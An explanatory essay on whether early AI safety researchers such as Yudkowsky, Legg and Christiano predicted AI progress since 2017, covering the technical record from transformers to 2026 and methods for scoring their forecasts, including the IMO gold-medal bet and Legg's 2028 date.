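# Did the researchers who worried about advanced AI predict its progress since 2017?

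## What happened after 2017, and who had been worrying

Since the early 2000s, a small number of people have argued publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) would one day match and then pass humans, and that this could end in catastrophe. The early safety researchers are those who made this argument before 2020 and worked on the problem, whether in institutes, in AI companies or on their own. AI has since improved very quickly, and some commentators now write that these researchers predicted it. Others reply that the researchers predicted only that something large would happen, and were as surprised as anyone by the form it took. Many of the researchers put dated expectations in writing, so we can check these claims.

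Most of them were trying to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary a good deal, so two forecasters who give dates for AGI may be predicting different things. One may mean a machine that passes a particular set of tests, and the other a machine that does every job more cheaply than a human worker.

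Nearly all the recent progress has come from neural networks. A neural network is a program that performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. These are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts with random values, then runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these last three steps a very large number of times. Deep learning is the practice of training large networks with many layers. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, usually counted in single arithmetic operations.

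A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the text so far, it produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. To generate an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Other skills can help a system predict text. For example, predicting the last line of a worked sum is much easier for a system that can do the sum.

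### The record, 2017 to 2026

In June 2017 eight researchers, nearly all at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The leading networks of the time processed a sentence one word after another, so the calculation for the tenth word had to wait for the ninth. A transformer processes all the words of a training sentence at once. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the word's query with the key of every word in the sentence. Closer matches get larger weights, and the word's new representation is the weighted average of all the values. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in a key, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that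 add up to one.

"Attention Is All You Need" was about improving machine translation. Its larger model beat the best earlier systems from English into German by more than two points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, after training for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The model's parallel calculation later mattered most, because it let engineers spread training over thousands of chips and so build much bigger networks.

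OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, did this with its GPT series. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the first GPT, in 2018, was a twelve-layer transformer trained as a language model. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. That gives about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, about 14,000 times what Vaswani and colleagues had reported for their larger translation model three years earlier.

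Because of its extra size, GPT-3 could often perform tasks it had no specific training for, given a few examples in its input or none at all. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as mostly absent in GPT-2. On some benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), GPT-3 beat systems trained specifically for that test, but on others it did not. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with the number of parameters. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, recalls that the usual reaction in May 2020 was to scoff at the waste of money, and that half a year later researchers were rushing to explain how they had predicted it all along, which is a good reason to trust only predictions with a date on them.

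In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that had been further trained, using human ratings of its answers, to respond to requests instead of continuing a text. It was the first system of this kind that large numbers of people used.

The next change came in September 2024, when OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1. Engineers train such a model by having it write out long attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, then strengthening whatever led to correct answers. Letting the model write for longer before it answers also helps. Results in mathematics, logic and coding were much better, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* points out that the skill did not carry over to errands such as booking a flight. For that reason, a senior employee at one AI company came to expect AGI later than before.

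Agents have since narrowed the gap. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again without a person at each step. In a post for the first anniversary of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the rise of agents to 2025, when products such as Anthropic's Claude Code began to automate software tasks that take a programmer hours.

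Todd (2026) gives some recent figures in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, the top score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. In tests by the research group METR, the best systems by April 2026 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue rate of $100 billion. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, which matters for any forecast stated in economic terms.

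On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part one half. This determines how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth curve. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, calls the hypothesis almost certainly the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

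The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Nobody could read that much in a day, but nobody had to. The account of the checking in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) runs as follows:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it there.
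- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Mathlib statement.
- Several proof checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The communities certified the result on November 21. On the same day, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which also covered a generalized form of the hypothesis, had found no errors either. Human understanding of the argument lags behind these checks. Rubinstein's draft guide to it had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen statements that the guide itself does not prove.

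The proof is unusually clear evidence for judging forecasts. Benchmark scores can rise because the answers, or similar problems, were in the training text, but there was no answer to the Riemann hypothesis to copy. However, a person chose the problem and worked on it with the model, so the AI did not do the mathematics entirely alone.

### Who had been worrying

The oldest group is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded under another name in 2000 and Nate Soares later led. According to *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a critical primer on the movement that grew up around these ideas, Yudkowsky is self-taught and also started a mailing list in 2001 to discuss AI far beyond human ability. For most of its history, MIRI did theoretical research on how to make such an AI safe. In early 2024 it turned mainly to persuading the public and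 governments, saying that trends in the field were "increasingly pointing to disaster".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry about advanced AI to a much wider readership.

Other worriers were building the technology. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of making AGI. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* quotes Legg writing a year earlier that "in general safety will come second to progress". Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on safety at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training on human ratings that ChatGPT later relied on. Amodei was also among the people pushing hardest there for larger models, and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj accuses people who feared the technology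 of supplying some of the pieces it needed. Their involvement also complicates scoring the forecasts, since some forecasters could help make their own predictions come true.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed, paid for much of the field's work. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, wrote at length about when advanced AI might arrive, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, built a quantitative model of the question in 2020. AI Impacts, a small research group under Katja Grace, mostly collected evidence, including other people's opinions. In 2016 Grace sent leading AI scientists a long survey and got 352 replies. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, jokes that nobody predicted the AI revolution except these respondents. If the joke is partly true, the worriers outpredicted ordinary AI researchers by less than their admirers suppose.

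Two people are harder to classify. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer with no institutional affiliation, wrote an influential essay in 2020 on what larger networks would bring. Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year scenario of AI progress in August 2021, joined OpenAI a year later, and left in 2024 to found a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

Kleske traces OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to a single subculture, and many of the people involved did read the same websites and go to the same conferences. But they did not share a forecast. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length in 2021 over whether AI would improve along fairly smooth trends or in sudden jumps. Amodei runs a company that trains some of the most capable models in existence, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the title of their book that everyone will die if anyone builds a superhuman one. So we can't say that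 the group as a whole predicted AI's progress. A group with opinions this varied will usually contain somebody who turns out to be right, and it is easy afterwards to remember that person as its spokesman.

### The two claims

Dylan Matthews, who started out as a skeptic, is a good witness for the first claim. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists (a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good) and wrote an article expressing dismay at how much they talked about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) retracts that criticism. In the summer of 2015, neither the transformer nor OpenAI existed, yet over the next decade several people Matthews had met at the conference staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important, though some moved to AI safety full-time only a little later. Matthews now trusts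 the community that made this bet "much, much more".

But Matthews credits them with something fairly modest, openness to the possibility of huge and rapid change, and acknowledges a "vast amount of internal disagreement" in the community. The post's most precise evidence is a set of forecasts made in 2024 about the following year or two. Language models were already famous by then, so these forecasts are weak evidence of what anyone foresaw in 2015. Matthews also now works for the former Open Philanthropy.

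Some writers make a much stronger claim about Kokotajlo's scenario. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", though he then listed several things that Kokotajlo had got wrong, including a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. Alexander was by then a volunteer on Kokotajlo's next project. Collier (2026) also called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

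Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, supports the second claim. In a recorded conversation in 2009, he told Yudkowsky that human-level AI might be thousands of years off. When people mocked this in 2023, he admitted the error in *On being wrong about AI* but denied that Yudkowsky had done much better. Aaronson says Yudkowsky expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, but no one did, and the advances came from making neural networks bigger, "in a way that neither of us expected". He says most AI experts missed this too, and that even in hindsight there seems to be no principle from which anyone should have predicted it.

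One commenter on the post summarized the charge as "Eliezer was right for the wrong reasons." Another compared it to Covid-19. Health authorities had warned for years of a pandemic from a respiratory virus, but they usually had influenza in mind. They were right about the broad outcome and partly wrong about how it would happen. Some people in the AI safety community accept a similar criticism of themselves. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay from within that community, discusses developments in how companies release their models that its members failed to anticipate, and argues that they could at least have raised these as possibilities.

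Aaronson also has an interest here, because he is the person under attack and his post is a defence of sorts. But he mainly regrets demanding proof only from people who expected dramatic change, and never from people who expected things to stay much the same, so the post does not dismiss the worriers. Matthews is discussing a whole community's predictions of where AI would end up, while Aaronson is mostly discussing one man's predictions of how it would get there, so they don't flatly contradict each other. They differ more on what to do next. Matthews would listen more respectfully to the same people's next strange prediction, and Aaronson is tempted to stop making predictions altogether.

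## Turning "they predicted it" into claims that can be scored

Matthews and Aaronson can both be right, because "they predicted it" packs several claims into three words. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for another, so any scoring has to start by separating them. Five parts cover most of what people mean:

- the end point, such as very capable AI at some time this century
- the technical method, such as neural networks rather than hand-written rules
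- the order of abilities, such as whether AI learns to write essays before it learns to fold laundry
- the dates
- the speed, meaning how long AI takes to get from one level to a much higher one, and whether it climbs steadily or jumps

Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson shows why the split matters. From 2008 onward they argued about whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, and Hanson disagreed. But both thought that machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive this century, so we can't use the arrival of very capable AI to decide which of them to trust and have to look at the points they disagreed on.

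The next step is to keep only statements that were public, dated and made before the outcome. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn found a case that shows why while rereading the debate for *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Years after the debate, Yudkowsky recalled arguing against Hanson that one AI design should generalize across many fields, since humans can design cars without a special part of the brain for it. 1a3orn searched the 700-page record for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument, though Yudkowsky does make some related claims there. He may have made it somewhere else, but even an honest memory is weak evidence, because the person remembering already knows the outcome.

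A statement should also come well before the outcome, unlike the 2024 forecasts that Matthews cites.

Then ask who would have been more surprised by what happened. This is 1a3orn's main criterion, and it gets around a common difficulty, which is that few predictions about AI are ever strictly refuted. Hanson thought well of Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts into a database by hand, and Yudkowsky thought it close to hopeless. A defender of Hanson could point out that the company behind Cyc still has customers, and that the approach might yet win in the end. Nothing in logic rules this out. But somebody who had believed Hanson in 2008 would have been far more surprised by today's language models, which have no need of Cyc's database, than somebody who had believed Yudkowsky. So Yudkowsky gets the point. (Over the whole debate, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done slightly better.)

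A forecast can also be right without showing any skill. Anyone who predicted in 2019 that AI researchers would still be using neural networks in 2022 was right, but nearly everyone expected that. This is why it helps to compare forecasts with a baseline, a forecast that takes little insight to make. Common baselines are "no change", a continuation of the recent trend, and what other informed people were predicting at the time.

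Baselines are harder to beat than they sound. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, individual forecasters failed to beat either "no change" or a simple extension of the trend on the 38 questions with known answers. This was partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly, or unlikely events that did not happen. AI benchmark scores have changed quickly, so "no change" should be much easier to beat on questions about them.

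The last step is to count all of a person's forecasts, including those nobody remembers. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred strange events and is exactly right about the probability each time. About ten of the events will happen, and a list of only those ten will make the person look prophetic. If there are too many forecasts to grade, the grader can take a sample, but should fix the rule for choosing it before looking at the results. 1a3orn did this by judging the clear predictions in a single document, the record of the debate.

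### Putting a number on surprise

The likelihood ratio compares two forecasters. If A gave probability *a* to what happened and B gave it probability *b*, the ratio is *a*/*b*. You then multiply your earlier odds by this ratio, following Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs. If you thought A's view and B's view equally likely to be right, and the ratio is 2, your odds become 2 to 1 in favour of A's view, a probability of about 67%.

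The Brier score measures the accuracy of one forecaster at a time. For each question, it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. The forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

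The log score is −log₂ *r*, where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in bits, and lower is again better. A forecaster who gave the outcome 50% scores one bit, and one who gave it 0% scores infinity. Subtracting one forecaster's log score from another's gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them.

Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. With the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is *b* but states *p* expects a score of *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*². The slope of this with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *b*), so the expected score is lowest at *p* = *b*.

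Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. This matters for AI, where the interesting events are often ones most people thought very unlikely.

### An example: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for pre-university students. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, three a day, with four and a half hours each day. About 8% of them win gold. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the contest's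 coordinators graded Google's answers and gave them 35 points out of 42. A year earlier, Google's systems scored 28, but they needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language.

Years earlier, superforecasters in the XPT had given this a 2.3% probability, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. They made these forecasts between June and October 2022, according to the announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

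Christiano and Yudkowsky had settled on the question earlier, in November 2021, while arguing about how suddenly AI would improve. Christiano published the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at under 8% and Yudkowsky at over 16%. They staked what Christiano called epistemic credit rather than money, and used the likelihood ratio to set the amounts. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), which is one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit.

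Taking the bettors' limits as exact figures gives these scores:

| Forecaster | Date | Probability | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| XPT domain experts | June–October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| Anyone who said 50% | – | 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |

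Yudkowsky did best of the four. The likelihood ratio favours him over Christiano by 2 to 1, and by about 7 to 1 over the superforecasters, who made their forecasts more than half a year later and so knew more. The Brier scores make the gaps look smaller, for the reason given above. Christiano, who had the most reason to dispute the result, confirmed that he had lost.

But Yudkowsky thought the result would probably not happen, so it would be misleading to say that he predicted it. A forecast of 50% would have scored better than his. His forecast also looks less impressive beside those of commenters on Christiano's post. One, who took Yudkowsky's side, believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance higher than 16%. Another gave 30%. A third set up a question on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, and a trader soon reported having pushed the price down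 from 58% to 40%. A price set by so few people is not very reliable, but anyone who had copied it would have outscored everyone named in the table.

The 2 to 1 ratio is also sensitive to when Christiano gave his estimate and how the deadline is read. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote a long note on how he would settle the bet, which appears on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Early in the 2021 conversation he had said "<4%". He doubled that figure within a week after looking at some problems and the scores needed for medals, without having seen any progress in AI. If he hadn't checked these, the ratio would have been 4 to 1. The note also addresses confusion about the deadline, because Yudkowsky had at one point referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano would have given about 10% to a version in which an AI could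 attempt the 2025 problems until December, which would make the ratio 1.6 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor.

Small differences in wording can reverse the verdict. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question in March 2021 that sounds the same, but *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires an AI whose code is public. The July 2025 results did not count, so the question stayed open, with forecasters later predicting August 2026. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar condition in the IMO Grand Challenge, the public contest that the bet drew on. He called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his own figure was for the technical capability.

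### How little one event settles

Christiano said in advance that if he lost, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) might rise, for example, from 25% to 40%. That would move the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold medal as evidence with a likelihood ratio of two. He was much less sure what it would imply about the two forecasters. At first he wrote that an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter thought this far too strong and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote.

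This seems right, because the formula assumes that the two men's numbers follow from their theories of AI, and mostly they didn't. Each had thought about the question for a few hours at most, and it came from a branch of mathematics where, as Christiano said, there was hardly any trend to extend. It was also the only clean disagreement they found. Yudkowsky had picked it because he thought Christiano was especially likely to be wrong about it, so one would expect Christiano to do worse on it than on a random question.

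Luck in the choice of problems also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) looked at difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Five of the six problems were rated 25 or less, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, and only two other problems in that period were as hard. Earlier systems could already solve, or nearly solve, problems about as hard as the five, and no system made progress on the sixth. On a more typical exam, the same models might have missed gold. They might also have won it more easily, since the score needed for a medal is lower when the problems are harder. Neither outcome would have changed how good the forecasters' reasoning was in 2021.

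Christiano made a second forecast in the same post, which people rarely mention. He gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, which under his rule was number 6 in 2025. No AI solved it, so a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.0016. Yudkowsky had not given a figure for this forecast, so it wasn't part of the bet. Scoring only the gold medal forecast would be selective.

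If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, it would take nearly ninety similar bets to tell the two apart with odds of 20 to 1 in his favour. Each bet would gain him one bit of evidence with probability 0.16 and lose him about 0.13 bits with probability 0.84, an average gain of 0.05 bits. Odds of 20 to 1 require 4.3 bits. The bets would also have to be independent, and forecasts about AI usually aren't, because a single advance can settle a dozen of them at once.

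Serious comparisons of forecasters use hundreds of questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared the Brier scores of language models and people on 464 questions. No early safety researcher left anywhere near that many numerical forecasts about AI. Scoring may never work well for the outcomes they cared about most. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and short-term questions that can stand in for the long-run ones are hard to find.

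### How such tests go wrong

Hindsight can bias a claim even when the evidence is a graph. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In a September 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said this was no great break from the earlier trend in playing strength. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had been able to "fiddle their hindsight" until they found a measure that made the result look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014. That is the right kind of answer, because nobody could have drawn the graph to fit AlphaGo, but it still left plenty of room for judgement. During the conversation, Christiano's own estimate of how far DeepMind's best Go system had run ahead of the trend rose from about five years to about ten.

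Hanson would rely only on rules that have already made successful predictions, because people can't tell by introspection whether a rule explains the past or whether they have bent it to fit. 1a3orn thinks this advice held up well in the debate. Hanson used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would converge and that developers would share improvements, and both happened.

Vague wording does more damage than hindsight, because it lets a forecaster be right whatever happens. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, imagines a financial pundit who keeps saying that something bad is brewing and a recession may be coming, though nobody can know when, and who takes credit whenever the market falls. More careful people make subtler versions of the same mistake. Christiano had written that before we have incredibly powerful AI, we will have AI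 that is merely very powerful. In a published discussion between the two, Yudkowsky replied that statements like this are often "true, but not the way the person visualized them". For example, before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, but it was the same reactor an hour earlier.

A reviewer of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* distinguishes forecasters, who work out what will happen and write it down, from astrologers, who are good at writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions of whatever happened. If people still seriously disagree about whether a prediction came true after its date has passed, the reviewer suggests, it may have been astrology. Some of both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions in their debate fail this test. For instance, Yudkowsky said that only a few insights separated the AI of the day from human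 level. If he meant that progress would come from a handful of big ideas, 1a3orn thinks Hanson's opposite view has held up better. If he meant that simple designs would turn out to be very general, Yudkowsky looks right.

People's most famous predictions are also poor evidence of their forecasting record, and famous misses are as unreliable as famous hits. Muehlhauser (2016), working for Open Philanthropy, tracked down the originals of many old AI forecasts. The best known is probably the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's statement in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it isn't clear that he meant human-level AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising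 a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and others who appeared in the article also accused the reporter of inventing quotations. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from three sets of people: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one man had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. An average over such a collection mainly reflects whose forecasts were included.

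Some people claim a good forecasting record without listing their predictions. Jotto999 mainly criticizes Yudkowsky, who had mocked Metaculus forecasters for changing their minds in predictable ways but had not entered his own forecasts there. Jotto999 also calls Yudkowsky's claim that he came off better than Hanson in their debate a "post-hoc opinion" and not a record. Jotto999 asks for forecasts that are written down in advance, clear enough for everyone to agree on the result, given with probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out a fluke. 1a3orn advises ignoring anyone who boasts of a great record but points to no specific predictions.

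Jotto999's standard is a good one for the word "record", but we shouldn't ignore everything that falls short of it. Hardly anybody in the field meets it, including most of Yudkowsky's critics, and it would exclude almost everything written about AI before 2015. We can still use a clear statement without a probability to judge who would have been more surprised, but it should count for less, and a grader should say how much the grade depends on their interpretation of the statement. Jotto999 does give Yudkowsky credit for making bets, including the one with Christiano.

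Graders often share the forecaster's views, because few other people want to read decades of old blog posts about AI. Alexander, for example, was working with Kokotajlo when he praised Kokotajlo's scenario. Critics can be just as partial. It helps to have people on both sides agree on what would count as true before anyone looks up the answer, or to remove the forecaster's name. The best protection is a verdict from someone who would have preferred the opposite one, as in the Olympiad bet.

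### Using a language model as the grader

A language model is an appealing alternative to partisan graders because it has no personal ties to the field and can apply the same written instructions to hundreds of old predictions in an afternoon. But language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers, and their verdicts can change with the order of the options. They are also trained on internet text, which includes a great deal of writing by early safety researchers and their admirers, and many retrospective claims about who was right. A model's verdict may simply repeat those claims.

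It is difficult to hide an outcome from a model whose training data describes it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes the same problem in tests of how well models forecast events that have already happened. Information from after the event can leak into such a test in many ways, making the model appear to predict an outcome it already had information about. Grading a claim requires knowing the outcome, but that knowledge does harm at the earlier step, when the model interprets a vague old sentence.

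One partial solution is to have a model whose training data ends before the event read the old text and write down what would make each prediction true or false. A second model, or a person, then checks these conditions against what happened. The older model could also supply a baseline by giving its own probability for each event, based on what people had published up to then. Beating that baseline would take some skill, because the best models in Lu's test had lower Brier scores than the human crowd, though they were still clearly worse than a group of expert forecasters. This method can't be used for much older predictions, because no language model from 2008 or 2015 was good enough. A model trained today only on old text could fill the gap, provided that its makers kept every later document out.

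## Checking the dates they gave for human-level AI

Few early safety researchers gave a date for AGI with a probability attached, and most of the deadlines they did give have not yet passed. We can still assess their forecasts, because several of them also dated smaller steps toward AGI, and surveys from the same years show what other informed people expected.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

The oldest dates were the least accurate. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, expected nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to kill everyone. In 2001 his institute was planning to build a superhuman AI itself, and guessed that the AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Neither technology existed in 2010, and the best-known language model at the end of 2020 was GPT-3, which was not at human level.

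In 2022, a critic collected dates like these to argue that people defer to Yudkowsky too readily, but admitted to cherry-picking the examples. Yudkowsky was also very young when he made these predictions. But he had organized his working life around these beliefs, so we can't dismiss them as idle remarks.

He later stopped naming dates. In the debate with Hanson, he thought machine intelligence would probably come this century, which is too broad to count as a date. He has since explained the difficulty with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, he says, we would know that the danger was growing but not when it would become acute, because nobody knows what the minimum is today. This position is reasonable, but it means he can't later claim credit for predicting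 the timing.

### Legg's date of 2028

In December 2009, shortly before co-founding DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote on his blog that human-level AI would arrive around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% confidence interval from 2018 to 2036, and he stuck to that forecast. He expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, so he thought the main obstacle would soon be finding the right algorithms rather than hardware. Al Fin (2009) reported the forecast somewhat scornfully in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, replying that human intelligence is not algorithmic and that the many predictions for 2020 or 2025 were probably wrong.

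Legg's optimism about algorithms came partly from neuroscience. In a passage in Foresight Institute's *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design?*, he calls the brain "a fairly sensible looking AGI design" and reports that leading experts expected to understand how it learns from reward within ten years. He thought the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would be much harder to understand. He expected little help from neuroscientists on it for at least five years, and guessed that machine learning researchers would come up with a substitute within ten.

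At the end of 2011 Legg repeated the forecast unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the single most likely year) of 2025, barring something like a nuclear war. A log-normal distribution suits waiting times because it never goes below zero and has a long tail on the late side. Its mode is e^(μ−σ²), its median is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ+σ²/2), where μ sets the typical wait and σ the spread, so the mean divided by the mode is e^(3σ²/2). Counting from 2011, his mean is 17 years away and his mode 14, so σ² = ⅔ ln(17/14) ≈ 0.13. The median is then 14 × e^0.13, or about 16 years, which falls in 2027.

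In an interview the same year, he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The log-normal version reaches 90% by about 2036. His two forecasts have nearly the same median, but their 90% dates differ by more than a decade.

In October 2023 Legg explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He said he had formed the view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use more of both increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Better algorithms would then make the computers and data more valuable, and attract more investment. On the trends of the time, at some point in the 2020s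 engineers would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he figured big things would start to happen then.

For text, at least, this prediction came true on time. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would get through about seven billion words in eighty years. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, more than thirty times as much text. However, the 2023 explanation may be tidier than the original one. In the 2009 passages quoted by Al Fin and the Foresight Institute, the argument rests on hardware and neuroscience, not on the growth of data. The date is on record from the time, but the argument from data relies partly on later memory.

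The dates for two of Legg's smaller predictions have passed. He expected computers capable of more than 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first one officially ranked above that speed, Frontier in Tennessee, appeared in 2022. In 2011 he also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but nobody had combined them in one system. The nearest match is Gato, a single network DeepMind published in 2022 that could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but did not process sound. Both predictions were a few years too early, a modest error for guesses made about a decade ahead.

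Whether the main forecast comes true will depend on what counts as human-level AI. Legg told Patel that he would want to see a machine match people on a very broad set of mental tasks, and then see people try hard and fail to find an ordinary task it couldn't do. He has since distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform, and full AGI as one that is also capable of exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. Minimal AGI is close to the definition he gave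 Patel. But a reader in 2009 might well have taken "human-level" to include the best human scientists, and by that definition Legg would now expect human-level AI after 2028 but still by 2036, the end of his original interval.

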